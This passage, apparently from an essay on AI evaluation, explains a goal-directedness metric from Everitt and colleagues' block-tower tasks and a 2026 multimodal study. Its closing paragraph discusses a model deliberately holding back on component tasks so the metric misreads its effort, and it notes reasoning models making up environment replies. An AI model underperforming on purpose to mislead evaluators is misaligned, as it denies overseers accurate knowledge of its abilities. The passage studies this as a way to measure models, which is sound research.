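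goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its skills allow, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. The researchers first had the model estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

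Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 9 centimetres high. The tallest two-block tower is 17 centimetres, and a random pair averages 15.3. One model is good at measuring single blocks, so the simulation predicts an average tower of 16.8 centimetres, but the model averages 16.1. Its goal-directedness is about 0.52. Another model measures badly even when measuring is its only task, so the simulation predicts 16.0, which matches its actual average. Its goal-directedness is 1, although its towers are lower than the first model's.

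The other tasks were to split blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and to do this without knowing the heights. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements, though the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close. A model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. These models are now well out of date, and the researchers couldn't include reasoning models systematically because they often made up the environment's replies.

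A low score may not mean that a model isn't trying. Doing several things at once is a separate skill, which tests of the individual parts don't measure. A juggler who can throw and catch one ball perfectly may drop five while trying as hard as possible. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the shortfall from the general decline in performance on longer texts, which removes one explanation based on ability. But motivational prompts had only a small effect, which would make sense if the models were already trying.

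*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, changes the task instead of predicting the result. The tester measures how well a model does on a step unaided, then with the correct results of the earlier steps, and then with false ones. Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of questions about charts unaided, but 85 per cent when the tester supplies the correct readings from the axes. Most of its failures would come from reading the chart, not from reasoning about it. The test doesn't show whether the model can't read charts well or doesn't take enough care over them.

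Everitt and colleagues also tried measuring persistence directly. In one task, they recorded whether the model started again when a tower of 15 blocks kept falling. In another, they counted how many times it measured a single block. They warn that language models can get stuck repeating an output, so a high count may reflect habit instead of determination.

The method assumes that a model does its best on the separate parts. A model that held back equally on the parts and the whole task could score 1, the same as a model trying its hardest. If it held back only on the parts, it could score above 1, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a sign that the tester has misjudged its abilities. Success on the whole task would then show, by the second condition in the Codex definition, that the model could have done better on the parts.
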